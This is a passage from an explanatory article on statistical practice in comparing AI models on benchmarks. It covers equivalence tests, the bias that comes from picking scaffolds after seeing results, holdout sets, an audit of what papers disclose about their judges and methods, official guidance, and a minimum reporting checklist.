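Full crossing soon requires many attempts. With four scaffolds, three templates and three runs of each combination, each model must attempt every task 36 times. A smaller design picks one scaffold and template at random for each task and uses that combination for every model. Effects common to all models still cancel, and the average gap between models covers all the scaffolds and templates, although the evaluator learns less about any particular combination. Judges are easier to cross completely, because several judges can score the same saved outputs without rerunning the agents.

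### Showing that an effect is negligible

An evaluator who can show that a procedural choice hardly matters can leave it out of later designs. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this. The evaluator can instead use an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the effect is large, and then tests whether the data rule that out.

The evaluator first sets a margin, such as 2 points, below which the effect would be too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of −2 points or lower, and another checks whether they rule out an effect of +2 points or higher, each at the 5% level. The data rule out both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

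With a 2-point margin, a 90% interval from −0.8 to 1.0 shows that the effect is negligible. An interval from 0.4 to 1.4 shows an effect that is probably real but still too small to matter. For the two models in the example, the interval within one scaffold runs from −0.3 to 6.3, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

If the true effect is zero, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is about

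$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{8.6\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2},$$

where δ is the margin and σ_d² is the variance of the paired differences, here roughly the share of tasks on which the two results disagree. With 20% disagreement and a 2-point margin, the test needs about 4,300 tasks. With 5% disagreement it needs about 1,070. Showing that a new scoring rule makes little difference is therefore relatively cheap, because it usually changes few results on the same outputs. Showing the same for a scaffold is much harder.

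An evaluator comparing models should test how much the gap between their scores changes. A template that raises model A by 2 points and lowers model B by 2 leaves their average score unchanged but moves the gap by 4 points. The margin also has to be smaller than the gaps the evaluator wants to interpret, so a 5-point margin is too wide to support a 3-point lead.

### Choosing the setup after seeing the results

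Suppose the two models are equally good on average across scaffolds. The developer of model A tests both in ten scaffolds and publishes the result most favourable to A. The highest of ten random draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points across scaffolds, A will appear to lead by about 1.54 × 2.1 = 3.3 points, even with unlimited tasks. The published interval would be narrow and would not account for the other nine scaffolds.

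Model A does lead in the scaffold its developer picked, but that result is misleading about the models in general. With a limited number of tasks, sampling noise would inflate the lead further, and that extra margin would disappear on new tasks.

Uneven effort has a similar effect. If the developer tries 20 scaffolds for its own model and only one for the rival, its own score will be about 2.8 points higher than in a typical scaffold. Developers can do this without intending to mislead, because they tend to investigate disappointing results from their own models more closely.

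Under the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should keep three separate sets of items: two to five items for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. They should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

Separate sets remove the lead that comes from sampling noise, but at these proportions they greatly reduce resolution. If the final comparison used only 100 to 150 of the 500 tasks, the paired standard error would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.6 and 4.5. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. An evaluator choosing among only a few settings could probably tune on 50 to 100 tasks and save the rest for the final comparison. Separate sets also don't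 correct for uneven tuning effort. To do that, the evaluator has to give every model the same number of tuning attempts.

Specifying the analysis in advance limits the remaining choices. Before testing, the evaluator writes down the main comparison, the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule, the treatment of errors, any equivalence margin and the point at which testing will stop. The network considers this good practice and describes it as agreeing on experiments and draft reports before the model arrives. Readers can then tell the planned comparison from any that were chosen after testing.

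A plan can't anticipate every bug, and the network's guidance also recommends debugging while an evaluation runs, such as by comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is sensible, but it can bias the comparison if evaluators look for faults only when a model scores below its developer's figure. They should also investigate surprisingly high scores, apply each fix to all the models, and publish the results from before and after it.

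### What published papers disclose

Anand's audit shows roughly how much of this information reaches readers. Five search queries, fixed in advance, found 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026, of which Anand randomly sampled 320. A language model successfully coded 312, quoting evidence from the text for each answer. Of those 312, 227 compared AI systems using a language-model judge. One caption gives this total as 92, but the published percentages work out to whole numbers of papers only if it is 227.

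| Information in the paper | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty or statistical test | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was run more than once | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the outputs | 15.9% |

To check the coding, a person read 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers or evidence. The person and the model agreed on 88% of the codes. The person found that 16.7% of these papers stated whether the evaluation had been repeated, and the model found that 20.0% did; they disagreed about only one paper. Thirty papers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the check makes it unlikely that the model missed many such statements. The 19.8% may even be too high, since it includes some papers that called the judge twice only to control for order.

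The uncertainty figure is less reliable, because Anand gives a range of 46% to 67% depending on the coder. The order-control figure probably makes practice look worse than it is, because many papers scored each output separately and so had no order to control.

A single run isn't necessarily a fault either, because its standard error already includes the random variation in individual attempts. A more serious problem is that up to about half of the papers report no uncertainty, so readers can't judge whether an improvement exceeds the noise.

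Poor disclosure doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong. Anand compared 60 reported improvements with the smallest difference that MT-Bench can detect. Of the improvements in papers that gave both the judge and the number of items, 40% exceeded that difference, compared with 24% of the rest. With so few papers, this gap could be due to chance, and most of the improvements were measured on benchmarks other than MT-Bench.

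### What official guidance asks for

The official documents all recommend reporting uncertainty, but they cover different parts of the problem. The international network's guidance gives the most detail on running a test. It calls for several trials per item, power calculations where possible, intervals or standard errors, and full records of inputs, outputs and settings. It also recommends checking a representative sample against human judgements when a language model scores the outputs. The guidance covers tests of models' capabilities but excludes agents, red teaming and the interpretation of results, so it does not explain how to decide whether two scores differ.

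NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmark practice also covers agents, and one of its three parts is about analysis and reporting. According to comments by researchers at Princeton University, the draft recommends reporting item-level results and qualifying claims. It identifies two sources of random variation, the model's sampling and the choice of items, and warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the conditions in which a task runs. For the two models above, an evaluator following this approach could report the 2.0-point standard error and mention scaffolds only as a caveat.

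The Princeton researchers want evaluations to require repeated runs, and they used five runs per task in their own research. Repeated runs make sense if the claim is that an agent succeeds consistently, but adding new tasks is usually more useful for ranking two models.

In a February 2026 report, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models as well as simple averages. These models estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tested the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simple averages on GPQA Diamond, but it relies on more assumptions, which NIST asks evaluators to state. The statistical model still wouldn't account for the effect of scaffolds unless the evaluator collected data on several of them.

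In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to include confidence intervals in almost every evaluation and to disclose their relationship with the developer. It gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100 but have overlapping intervals, so there may be no statistical reason to prefer either.

That conclusion is correct for 100 questions, but checking whether the intervals overlap is a poor general test. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the 95% intervals run from 80.7% to 85.3% and from 84.9% to 89.1%. They overlap, yet the difference is significant even in an unpaired test (p = 0.012). Computing a confidence interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

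Readers also need to know what an error bar shows. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error and often don't label them. Such a bar is about half as long as a 95% interval, so a gap between two models can look much more certain than it is.

### The case for one cheap protocol

Fuller testing can cost so much that it delays results or limits them to a few models. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running the full set of nine agent benchmarks at more than $47,000. They project that a balanced selection of tasks would rank models about as reliably for $19,000. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, with a slightly lower target reliability of 0.71.

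These savings come from spreading tasks over more benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This applies to ranking models on varied agent tasks. Someone who wants the best model for repairing software would gain little from adding customer-service tasks. The projections also leave out the work of setting up each benchmark.

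A single fixed protocol has advantages over a more elaborate design. It is quick enough to run on every new model, its scores stay comparable over time as long as nothing changes, and it gives evaluators less opportunity to choose a favourable setup. It is also precise enough to detect large gaps. In the example, a gap of more than 5.7 points measured in one scaffold would be significant even after allowing for variation between scaffolds.

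Its weakness is that it repeats the same bias every time. If the scaffold suits one company's models, those models keep their advantage in every update, and other developers have an incentive to adapt their models to the test.

A reasonable compromise is to run every model under a cheap protocol, then test the close contenders more fully. The second round should include every model within the margin of error, not only one that scored lower than expected, and it should use new tasks because the early leader may have been lucky. An occasional crossed study, which runs a few models with each of several scaffolds, can estimate the scaffold variance to include in error bars until the next such study. The international network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice and which items evaluators with little money should test first.

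### A minimum report

For the two invented models, an accurate headline would be that A's solve rate was 3 percentage points higher than B's in one scaffold, and that the test doesn't settle which model is better. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.9 to 6.9 points, should be included in the headline, with a note that it doesn't account for variation between scaffolds.

Evaluators can publish item-level results without revealing the questions by listing an anonymous number, a group label and each model's result for each item. This lets other people calculate the paired and clustered errors. The table lists the minimum for a published comparison.

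| What to report | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, including whether it concerns a model or a model in a particular scaffold | An interval that leaves out a relevant source of variation |
| Benchmark version, number of items and known faults | Too few items, or scores from different tests |
| Model version, provider, dates and sampling settings | Differences in how providers served the model |
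| Full prompt, scaffold version, tools, and limits on time, tokens and memory | An advantage that comes from the setup |
| Scoring code, or the judge's version and instructions, with a human check of a sample | Rejected correct answers, accepted wrong ones and biased judges |
| The gap between models with a labelled 95% interval, and the sources of variation it covers | Differences that chance could explain, and error bars that look too short |
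| Results for every item and run | Ignored pairing or clustering, and inconsistent performance |
| The gap under each template, judge or scaffold tested | Rankings that depend on one procedural choice |
| Number of errors, refusals and excluded attempts for each model, and how they were scored | Missing results that favour one model |
| Every setup tried for each model, and the data used to choose among them | Lucky selection and uneven tuning |
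| The plan made before testing, with later changes and their effect on the gap | Analyses chosen because of their results |
| The evaluator's financial and other ties to the developers | A motive to favour one model |
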